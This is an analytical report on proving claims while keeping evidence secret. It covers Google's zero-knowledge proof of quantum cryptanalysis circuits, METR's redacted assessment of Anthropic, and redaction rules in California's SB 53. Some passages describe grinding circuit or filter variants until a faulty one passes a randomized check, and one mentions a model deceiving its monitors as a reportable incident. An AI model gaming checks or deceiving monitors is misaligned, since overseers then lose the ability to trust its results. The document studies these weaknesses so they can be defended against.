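The checker learns nothing about x, because the random number makes s equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Anyone could invent a convincing record of the exchange by choosing c and s first and then working out the t that fits. A cheat can prepare for one challenge this way, but not for the other ten, so she passes one time in eleven. Real systems have so many possible challenges that her chance is negligible.

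The prover can do without the checker by computing the challenge herself, as a hash of t. She can't choose a t to suit the challenge, because every change to t produces a new, unpredictable challenge. Cryptographers call this the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, and Google used a closely related method to choose its test inputs.

### Checking a secret circuit

Google had to prove that it possessed a circuit of a certain size that adds points on secp256k1 correctly for most inputs. Point addition accounts for most of the attack's computation, and earlier papers had explained how to build the rest. Ordinary computers generally can't simulate large quantum circuits, but they can simulate Google's because those circuits use only a restricted set of operations.

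The researchers wrote a public program to check the private circuit and ran it inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof that a program ran correctly without revealing its private input. The program computes a SHA-256 hash of the circuit, which Google published as a commitment. It then generates 9,024 test inputs, simulates the circuit on each, and counts the circuit's qubits and gates. It stops with an error if any answer is wrong or if the counts exceed limits that Google has published, so a proof that the program finished shows that the circuit passed.

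To make that proof, the virtual machine records the state of a simulated processor at each of billions of steps. It divides the record into pieces of about four million instructions, proves that each piece is correct and combines the results into one short proof. Outsiders check it with a verification key, which ties the proof to that particular checking program.

The whole attack needs 28 point additions. Each one also needs 16 more qubits and 3 × 2^16 more gates to look up one of the points, so the total number of gates is:

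28 × (gates for one addition + 3 × 2^16)

| | Fewer qubits | Fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| Proved limit on qubits, one addition | 1,175 | 1,425 |
| Proved limit on Toffoli gates, one addition | 2.7 million | 2.1 million |
| Qubits for the whole attack | 1,191 | 1,441 |
| Toffoli gates for the whole attack | 81 million | 64 million |

Google rounded the last two rows up in its announcement. The proof doesn't cover the headline figures of 500,000 physical qubits and nine minutes. Those figures depend on assumptions about hardware, such as one error per thousand physical operations, which experts still have to judge.

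### What 9,024 tests can prove

If a circuit gives the wrong answer for a fraction e of all inputs, its chance of passing 9,024 random tests is (1 − e)^9024:

| Share of inputs the circuit gets wrong | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4 in 10^40 |
| 0.1% | about 0.0001, or 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.01% | 41% |

These figures apply only if the prover can't pick the inputs. Google's program generates all 9,024 inputs from a hash of the circuit's bytes, so changing a single gate replaces all of them.

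A dishonest prover could still try many versions of the circuit until one passed. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how contestants did this openly in a competition with the same kind of test. They added pairs of operations that cancel out, which left the circuit's function unchanged but produced a new set of test inputs. They repeated this until a slightly faulty circuit passed. For a circuit that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, that takes about 8,300 attempts, which is easy for a computer. The competition allowed 2^48 variations, enough to hide an error rate of nearly 0.4%. Hiding a 1% error rate would take more than 2^130 attempts, which nobody can make.

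The proof therefore rules out an error rate of 1%, which is all Babbush and colleagues claim, but not one of 0.1%. An error rate of 1% is low enough for this purpose, because even if errors in all 28 additions accumulated, the attack would fail at most 28% of the time, and the attacker could run it again.

An AI developer using this method would need to be more careful. Suppose it wanted to prove that a secret safety filter had blocked 9,024 dangerous prompts. Each trivial change to the filter would produce a new set of prompts, so the developer could keep changing it until it got a favourable set, and conceal that one dangerous prompt in a thousand gets through. The remedy is to publish the filter's hash before an outside body announces a random number, and to generate the prompts from that number, so that the developer has only one attempt.

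### A forged proof with no gates

On 17 April, Google's checking program accepted a proof for a circuit that supposedly used 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations in total and no Toffoli gates. These figures made the circuit appear to beat both of Google's, but a correct count would have included almost six million Toffoli gates. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the security firm had found bugs in the checking program and had made no advance in quantum computing. One bug allowed a malformed circuit file to perform resource-intensive operations that the program didn't count. Another let the circuit do things that are impossible on a quantum computer.

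Google fixed the program and the proof. Its scientific claim still held because its circuits hadn't relied on the bugs. The revised paper gives new hashes for the same circuits because Google now hashes the original files instead of a processed version. The paper explains this change, and the old code remains available so readers can still check the old hashes.

The forgery was obvious because it claimed zero gates. Had Trail of Bits claimed 1,150 qubits and two million gates, experts might have believed it, and they could not have detected the forgery from the proof. In an ordinary paper, they could have read the circuit and seen the trick. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs shift trust rather than eliminate the need for it, in this case from quantum scientists to the people who write compilers and proof software. The firm could find the bugs only because Google had published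 its checking program with good instructions.

Another weakness, which Babbush and colleagues acknowledge is ironic, is that the proof's final step relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge such a proof. A permanent record of these proofs would need trustworthy dates so that readers in 2040 could distinguish a proof made in 2026 from one made after such computers existed.

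In the invented virus evaluation, a developer could prove that a hidden set of answers and a hidden answer key produce a score of 71 under a public grading program, but it would first have to let outsiders attack that program. It could not prove that the virologists' verdict was sound, because no program can check that. The proof also would not show that the model wrote the answers, which is harder to prove.

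### The secret lasted two months

On 1 June, Gidney congratulated André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria on matching Google's circuits. The circuits in Schrottenloher's paper, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He released his code and explained the design in full.

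Multiplication is the most resource-intensive part of adding two points. A few months before the proofs, Google's team had described in a paper on a different quantum algorithm how to do such multiplications with less memory. Schrottenloher read the team's earlier work and applied the idea to elliptic curves. Gidney admits that his team knew anyone could do this and had not expected the secret to last the year.

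In late May the company Eigen Labs opened the competition that Long and colleagues describe, in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents improved one another's circuits in public. One of the organisers, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, was also an author of Google's paper. By 26 July the best entry needed 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates. The product of those two numbers, a rough measure of the total resources a circuit needs, was less than half that of Google's circuit. The contest set a slightly easier task, but a version adapted to the full attack, with 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates, still needed fewer of both than Google's circuit. In September, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) presented another open circuit, with about 45% fewer gates than the limit for Google's faster design.

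These open circuits are also better evidence for Google's estimate than the proof was. Ivezic (2026), a consultant who advises companies on quantum risk, points out in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that security teams can now test the numbers themselves.

### Publishing openly or buying time

Gidney now thinks such proofs are the wrong approach and writes, "We should just publish openly." Few people work on quantum computing, and he argues that announcing a secret solution can attract many more to the problem. He says Google's paper directly caused the competition. He also thinks that knowing a solution exists can make it much easier to find. As a student, the statistician George Dantzig solved two open problems because he mistook them for homework. Gidney's third concern is coercion, because a zero-knowledge proof hides the method but identifies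 the people who know it, and a government or a criminal gang could force them to reveal it. If a quantum computer already existed, he says, publishing such a proof would be "idiotic".

The attention and the hint come mostly from the estimate rather than the proof. Google could have avoided both only by publishing nothing, which would have left defenders with the old figure of 9 million qubits. Open publication, however, removes the risk of coercion, because nobody has a secret left to extract.

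Delaying publication can help because replacing cryptography takes years, and every system that switches before attackers learn the method is safe from it. Babbush and colleagues compare their decision to coordinated disclosure, in which researchers may delay publication for longer when a flaw is hard to fix. The principle is reasonable, but Google gained very little time. Its own plan for replacing vulnerable cryptography runs to 2029, and the circuits stayed secret for two months, during which nobody had a machine that could run them. Trail of Bits adds that a proof doesn't replace the details defenders normally receive when an embargo ends.

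Secrecy is more valuable when an attack works on existing computers and outsiders are unlikely to find it before defenders finish repairs. Secrecy can't protect messages that adversaries have already copied. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes an advisory in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later.

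### Attacks found by AI in 2026

Between July and December, AI companies disclosed weaknesses that their models had found in the mathematics of cryptography, and they did so in very different ways:

| Findings | Who saw them early | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK and shortened AES, July | HAWK's designers, the US government and industry | Full papers |
| Lattice cryptography, 30 November | Outside cryptographers | Papers and an expert assessment |
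| Weaknesses in cryptography now in use, December | The US government and some companies | A warning that they exist |

The July attacks came from Claude Mythos Preview. One exploited a flaw in HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard, that two rounds of expert review had missed. Anthropic reported that the model found the flaw in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The model also sped up an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. That form has only seven of the cipher's ten rounds, and the attack requires an impossible amount of data.

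Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June and published its attacks on HAWK and a shortened version of AES in full the next month. The decision to publish was easy because no working system used either one. According to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum, the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the public announcement, though they had already had weeks to study the attack. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it. The AES result was harder to check, and two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month on it. The company held back full details of several other attacks because it hadn't finished studying them, not because they were dangerous.

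The November results concerned lattices, the mathematical basis of the main new standards meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic showed them to several outside experts from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November, two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on the same day as the papers, concludes that the new quantum attack is no practical threat to the standards because it would need far more than 2^1000 operations. The group expects the attack to improve, but advises organisations to continue moving to the new standards because the old systems are much easier to break with a quantum computer.

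This is a good model for a finding that is alarming but not immediately usable. The public got the mathematics together with an independent opinion of what it meant. CIRG also asked AI companies to report which systems their models had failed to break and how much effort they had spent trying. That would help with selective reporting, because a company that publishes only successful attacks leaves out the failed ones, which are evidence that a system is secure.

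### The discoveries that remain secret

On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography. It did not identify the affected systems (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

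Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

The public has much less evidence in this case than it had for Google's estimate, which came with numbers and a proof. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the US standards agency has said very little, that the experts who know more are sworn to secrecy, and that everyone else is working from "breadcrumbs". Some indirect evidence suggests that the danger is real. British officials have confirmed that an undisclosed problem exists, and Anthropic and OpenAI have taken on the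 expense of moving the replacement of their own cryptography forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Secrecy may be more useful here than it was for Google's circuits. The joint statement doesn't reveal whether the attacks need a quantum computer, but if they don't, publishing them could help criminals immediately. But Gidney's objections still apply. Every capable laboratory can now tell from the announcements that there is something to find, and two companies have already found weaknesses independently. The time gained may be short, so it matters that officials are using it to press for faster replacement.

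The companies could provide stronger evidence without revealing their methods. If an attack is practical, they could ask an outside body for a new public key and return the matching private key, which would prove that they can break that kind of key. But a public demonstration would identify the vulnerable system, so for now they might have to demonstrate the attack privately to a few independent cryptographers, who would then publish their conclusion.

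A salted hash would reveal even less. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check this without the dates of discovery. Each company could hash its dated test records and its first report to the government, and put the hash in a public log now. That wouldn't prove the dates are correct, but it would prevent either company from quietly changing them before an investigator asks to see the files.

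## METR's assessment of Anthropic: a public verdict on redacted evidence

A company that won't publish its evidence can let an outsider read it and publish a conclusion. Anthropic has done this since 2025 with METR, the non-profit that publishes the time-horizon estimates. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A British parliamentary committee asked for the full text, and Anthropic refused.

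Anthropic says it withheld the evidence because other AI companies could use it to move faster. The evidence is not a recipe for a virus or an attack on a cipher.

### Reviews of Anthropic's own reports

METR began by checking documents that Anthropic had written. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic judged the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible. Sabotage risk is the danger that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could compare them and comment on the cuts. METR was pleased with the process but did not think it would withstand a developer that tried to game the review. An evaluator can find weak arguments in the documents a developer hands over, but will probably not notice if the developer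 kept one back.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 as it stood on 11 February 2026 and again as it stood on 3 March. It published both reviews, each with an appendix listing the differences between them. This gives some protection against silent revision, because a reader who has only the March report can learn from METR that an earlier one existed. It is weaker protection than an append-only log because METR could replace the files on its own website, though Anthropic could not.

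METR also wrote two reviews of a section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It advises readers to use the original review, which covers the section as METR first received it. This is good advice because, if a company improves its report in response to criticism, someone who reads only the final versions can't tell how strong its original argument was.

METR's original criticism was that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic based this claim partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that its own earlier research had found people poorly calibrated when they answer such surveys.

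That report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But it relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey, which the public saw only in summary, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest. A company can therefore withhold most of its evidence without redacting anything, by leaving it out of the report. An evaluator's statement about redactions needs to cover those omissions too.

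### Four companies and a quiet way out

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, extended the arrangement to Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. It examined whether AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose in the public report, but had no editorial control over the public report itself.

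In one sentence of the public report, METR says that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Readers of a redacted document usually have to guess how much the gaps matter, but here METR had seen the missing material and told them.

Companies could also leave the exercise without public notice. This probably made it easier to recruit four competitors for a pilot, but it allows the kind of selection that Arena allowed on its leaderboard. A company with an alarming private report would have the most reason to leave, and readers of the public report could not tell whether a fifth company had started. METR could keep the option and still publish how many companies started, without naming those that withdrew.

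### What METR may say about a redaction

METR described its approach to transparency in a post of 14 October 2026, and the assessment it published three weeks later summarises the terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. These terms came from a private agreement, unlike the redaction duties that some laws impose.

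In the invented virus evaluation, the outside evaluator might read every transcript and agree with the virologists that the model needs extra safeguards, and the developer might then remove the transcripts from the evaluator's report. The terms would let the evaluator publish the verdict, state that the developer removed something, and add that the verdict depends on it. The public still couldn't check the verdict, but it would know that the published report omits the main reasons for it.

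METR's statement in May that nothing important was missing is more credible because METR also had the right to say that something important was missing. It said so in November, in the same kind of statement.

One weakness of the terms is that describing a redaction can reveal the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that some redactions were hard to describe clearly for this reason. Anthropic may redact any non-public information, so it can also limit how much METR explains about what is missing.

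### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

For the November assessment, METR conducted its own investigation rather than reviewing a company document. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

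Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic was free to turn down particular requests. METR relied on records and interviews. It did not ask to use the unreleased models and did not get to use them. The date each model became available to most employees was especially useful because it let METR place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

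METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The team was not unanimous. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
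| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of models or assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

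The estimate is so sensitive because it is a ratio of two slopes. In an invented example, a company's best model scores 100 in March 2024, 116 in October 2025 and 135 in October 2026. The score rises by 16 points in 19 months, or about 10.1 a year, and then by 19 points in a year, which is 1.9 times as fast. Now suppose the middle model should have scored 119. Correcting that three-point error raises the earlier rate to 12 points a year and lowers the later one to 16, so the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.3. METR gives two possible explanations for its own figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, much as in this example, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

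METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more of them. In informal emoji polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, though someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, consistent with its criticism of Anthropic's survey in the spring.

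Short summaries of the result omitted some of these qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the result applied only to well-specified tasks.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It says the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. This disclosure is much better than the single general notice in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report.

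Anthropic did let METR publish some internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could suggest that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend, and including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

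The redactions seem to matter most for METR's predictions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. A bottleneck might be a shortage of computing power for experiments, which would limit progress however quickly AI wrote the code. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. Readers can dispute the figure of 1.9 because they can see the scores and the alternative analyses, but they have to trust METR on the more alarming question of whether progress will keep accelerating.

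METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. So the public is missing evidence from which another evaluator might have drawn a different conclusion.

According to METR, Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. Such details are hard to classify as either hazards or trade secrets. A training method that would speed up a competitor is part of Anthropic's commercial lead, and if AI is advancing dangerously fast, it is also a risk to everyone.

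### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August 2026, before METR's assessment, Anthropic published a risk report in which it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors as a belief that the work was not yet moving twice as fast.

METR read a private version of the report. As Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate the speed-up behind one of Anthropic's main indicators, and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

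The public sentence was not false, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it left out how close the estimate was to the limit and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. The omission can be large. Suppose the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| Central estimate | Would "not yet by a factor of 2" be accurate? | Chance that the true figure is above 2 |
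|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Yes | 5% |
| 1.8 | Yes | 25% |
| 1.97 | Yes | 46% |

A reader of the public report could reasonably have assumed that the top row applied. A reader of the private report would have assumed something near the bottom row, or perhaps the middle one given Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high. A company with a warning threshold would probably be safe in the first case but would have nearly even odds of being safe in the second.

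Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Its best guess was below two, it suspected the true figure was lower still, and a public summary has to simplify. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed with the company's main conclusion that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

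The November estimate of "twice as fast" doesn't prove the August sentence wrong either, because METR compared Anthropic's pace of progress with its earlier pace, whereas Anthropic was describing how much AI helped. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. By that simple calculation, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 divided by 1.2).

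Leaving out the private report's sentence about plausibly exceeding two is harder to defend. That sentence was safe to publish because it contains no training method and would be of no use to a competitor. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review in November, and the wording is now public. This omission shows that a redacted summary can mislead without being false, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed what was missing.

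When a company reports that a result is below a threshold, the public version of the report should include the central estimate and the range, even if the method stays secret. An evaluator who has read both versions should also state whether the public one gives the same impression as the full one, because checking each sentence for accuracy would not have caught this problem.

### The parliamentary request

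On 27 November, Liam Byrne sent a letter to Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland. Byrne chairs the House of Commons committee that covers business, innovation, science and trade. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he asked for the complete assessment by 4 December, or else an explanation of each redaction.

White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied on the day of the deadline. Anthropic would not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, which it said was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave this as the only reason for all the redactions. She said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, which she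 described as a trade-off the company was still assessing.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and narrowed the request to a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies put competition with each other ahead of public safety.

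The second request is harder to refuse. A committee of MPs does not train AI models, so the document could help a competitor only if somebody leaked it. A leak is a real risk because a committee has many members and staff, few of whom will have handled secrets of this kind. But Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few members and a technical adviser read the report at its London office without taking copies.

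White's letter contains another argument for wider access, although she did not intend it as one. She mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI safety laws to include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help build better ones. Enforcing that limit would require measuring how fast the process is going. METR has made one of the few outside measurements, but legislators who wanted to write such a law can't see most of the evidence behind that measurement.

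Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress go further and subpoena Anthropic, which would replace a request with a legal order. He would have preferred fewer redactions, but he accepts them if the assessment could not have happened without them.

### Relying on one reader

METR depends on the companies it assesses for access and also receives free tokens from them. A company that dislikes a report could refuse to take part in the next one. METR responds that it takes no payment for the work and had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Its record partly supports this, since it rejected the argument in Anthropic's February report and corrected the impression left by the August one. Anthropic nevertheless expanded METR's access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October the company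 gave METR's researchers the same kind of access to internal systems as employees for safety reviews.

However, the November finding is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because "Anthropic is improving twice as fast" is good news for the company's investors, even though it is a warning to people who worry about AI. A finding that Anthropic's progress had stalled would have better tested whether the company would let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion.

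METR also has to protect the confidential information it receives. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. In an August security update, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to get internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

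Strict confidentiality makes leaks less likely, but it leaves few people, even inside METR, able to check the work. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded on X that the redactions made the assessment harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds.

Six weeks before the assessment appeared, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that talk of outside "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. Accountants certify a company's books using rules that other accountants know, but METR had no such rules for weighing interviews, compute figures and benchmark trends against one another. Other researchers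 need to see the evidence to work out what those rules should be.

A second evaluator would be the most useful addition. The November assessment took roughly half a person-year of work, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size to support. The second team should read the same documents and write down its estimate before seeing METR's. If both teams estimated about two, outsiders would have much better reason to believe it, even with every redaction in place. The drawback is that a second organisation would hold documents that someone could steal.

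METR could also publish a salted hash of each redacted passage now, with a different salt for each. If Byrne's committee later receives a confidential copy, it could use the hashes to confirm that it has the text METR wrote in November. Because each passage has its own hash, Anthropic could reveal one passage and its salt to the committee without revealing the rest. The salts are essential because some passages may be a single number, which someone could otherwise find by hashing likely values.

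The secrets should also have an expiry date, which White's letter doesn't offer. Details of how a company trained its models in 2026 will be worth much less to a competitor once the industry has moved on to newer methods. Anthropic could agree to release the redacted passages after, say, two years, except for any that an outside reviewer still considers dangerous. Publication would come too late to affect decisions about the 2026 models, but it would let readers check whether METR had judged the evidence well and decide how far to trust its next verdict.

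## Laws that require publication and permit redaction

METR could comment on Anthropic's redactions because Anthropic had agreed to it. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest AI developers to publish safety documents and explain any redactions. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a code of practice under which developers send full reports to a regulator. All four let developers withhold dangerous details from the public, but they differ in whether anyone outside the company reads those details.

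### What California requires

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

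The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of those risks, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

The developer may redact either document only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

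In the invented virus evaluation, the developer could replace a passage with the note "340 words removed for public safety: laboratory steps for growing a virus". Readers would learn how much was removed, what it covered and why, but the note would be of very little use to a criminal. California's law doesn't require this much detail. Federal agencies that release documents under the Freedom of Information Act must normally mark how much they have deleted and which exemption they relied on, and California could have copied that rule.

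### Leaving things out without redacting them

The redaction rule has a large gap, because a transparency report needs to contain only summaries. A developer must explain any redaction and keep the removed text, but these duties don't cover details it never put in the report. In the virus evaluation, the company could report only that "testing showed a need for extra safeguards." SB 53 would then not require it to keep the five scores or the transcripts, because they were never in the document.

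The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is more useful against selective reporting. A developer that ran the test five times and published only the score of 52 might well violate the ban, unless it had acted reasonably and in good faith. But to prove a violation, the state's attorney general would need the other four scores, which the developer may have deleted.

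New York came close to solving this problem. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill that passed in 2025 required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the testing, and to keep these records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. It also let the attorney general see the unredacted safety protocol on request. A draft from the New York State Legislature required developers to keep the dates of any revisions to that protocol. Legislators later removed the requirement for test records and the attorney general's right of access. Both provisions would have helped a future investigator more than a description of each redaction.

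The California Legislature passed similar rules in its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have given the attorney general access to an unredacted protocol with a dated history of changes.

SB 53 gives some protection against unannounced revisions. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the developer doesn't have to keep the old version online, and the law has no equivalent rule for edits to a transparency report.

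Publishing a framework in full also achieves little if its commitments are weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many commitments depended on phrases such as "as appropriate", and some had weakened over time without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework under SB 53. A partly redacted framework with firm commitments could therefore be easier to enforce than an unredacted one with vague commitments.

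### Redactions in Anthropic's 2026 reports

The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists one item as "[Appendix redacted]". Readers can tell that an appendix is missing and where it was, but not its subject, its length or why Anthropic removed it. The appendices on either side concern protection levels and the security of model weights, so the missing one may also be about security. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR's copy of the report contained five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

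It is unclear whether California's redaction rule applies to Anthropic's risk report. The rule covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic writes that the report may meet some legal requirements, but that separate compliance documents address SB 53's specific definitions. A company's most detailed account of its risks may therefore fall outside the rule.

Anthropic removed the whole description of one incident from its August report, but it published a criticism of that redaction by the Claude model that reviewed the draft. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that the incident was among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models are aligned, and that the company could have published a more general description. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair. Readers still don't know what happened, but they know that the omission matters and that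 a smaller one was possible. An independent human reviewer could comment on every redaction in this way, with more authority.

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company reads a nearly unredacted report. The reviewer then states publicly whether the reasons for the redactions are convincing and reasonably balanced against the public's interest in transparency, and whether any redactions affect the reviewer's disagreements with the company.

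These are the right questions, and a legislature could adopt them. But the policy requires the review only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders decide whether a report meets these conditions, although many employees see the full version and can object.

### An incident report under SB 53

A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if it discovers, for example, that a model used inside the company has deceived its monitors in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state's reporting form requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such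 as the police, within 24 hours.

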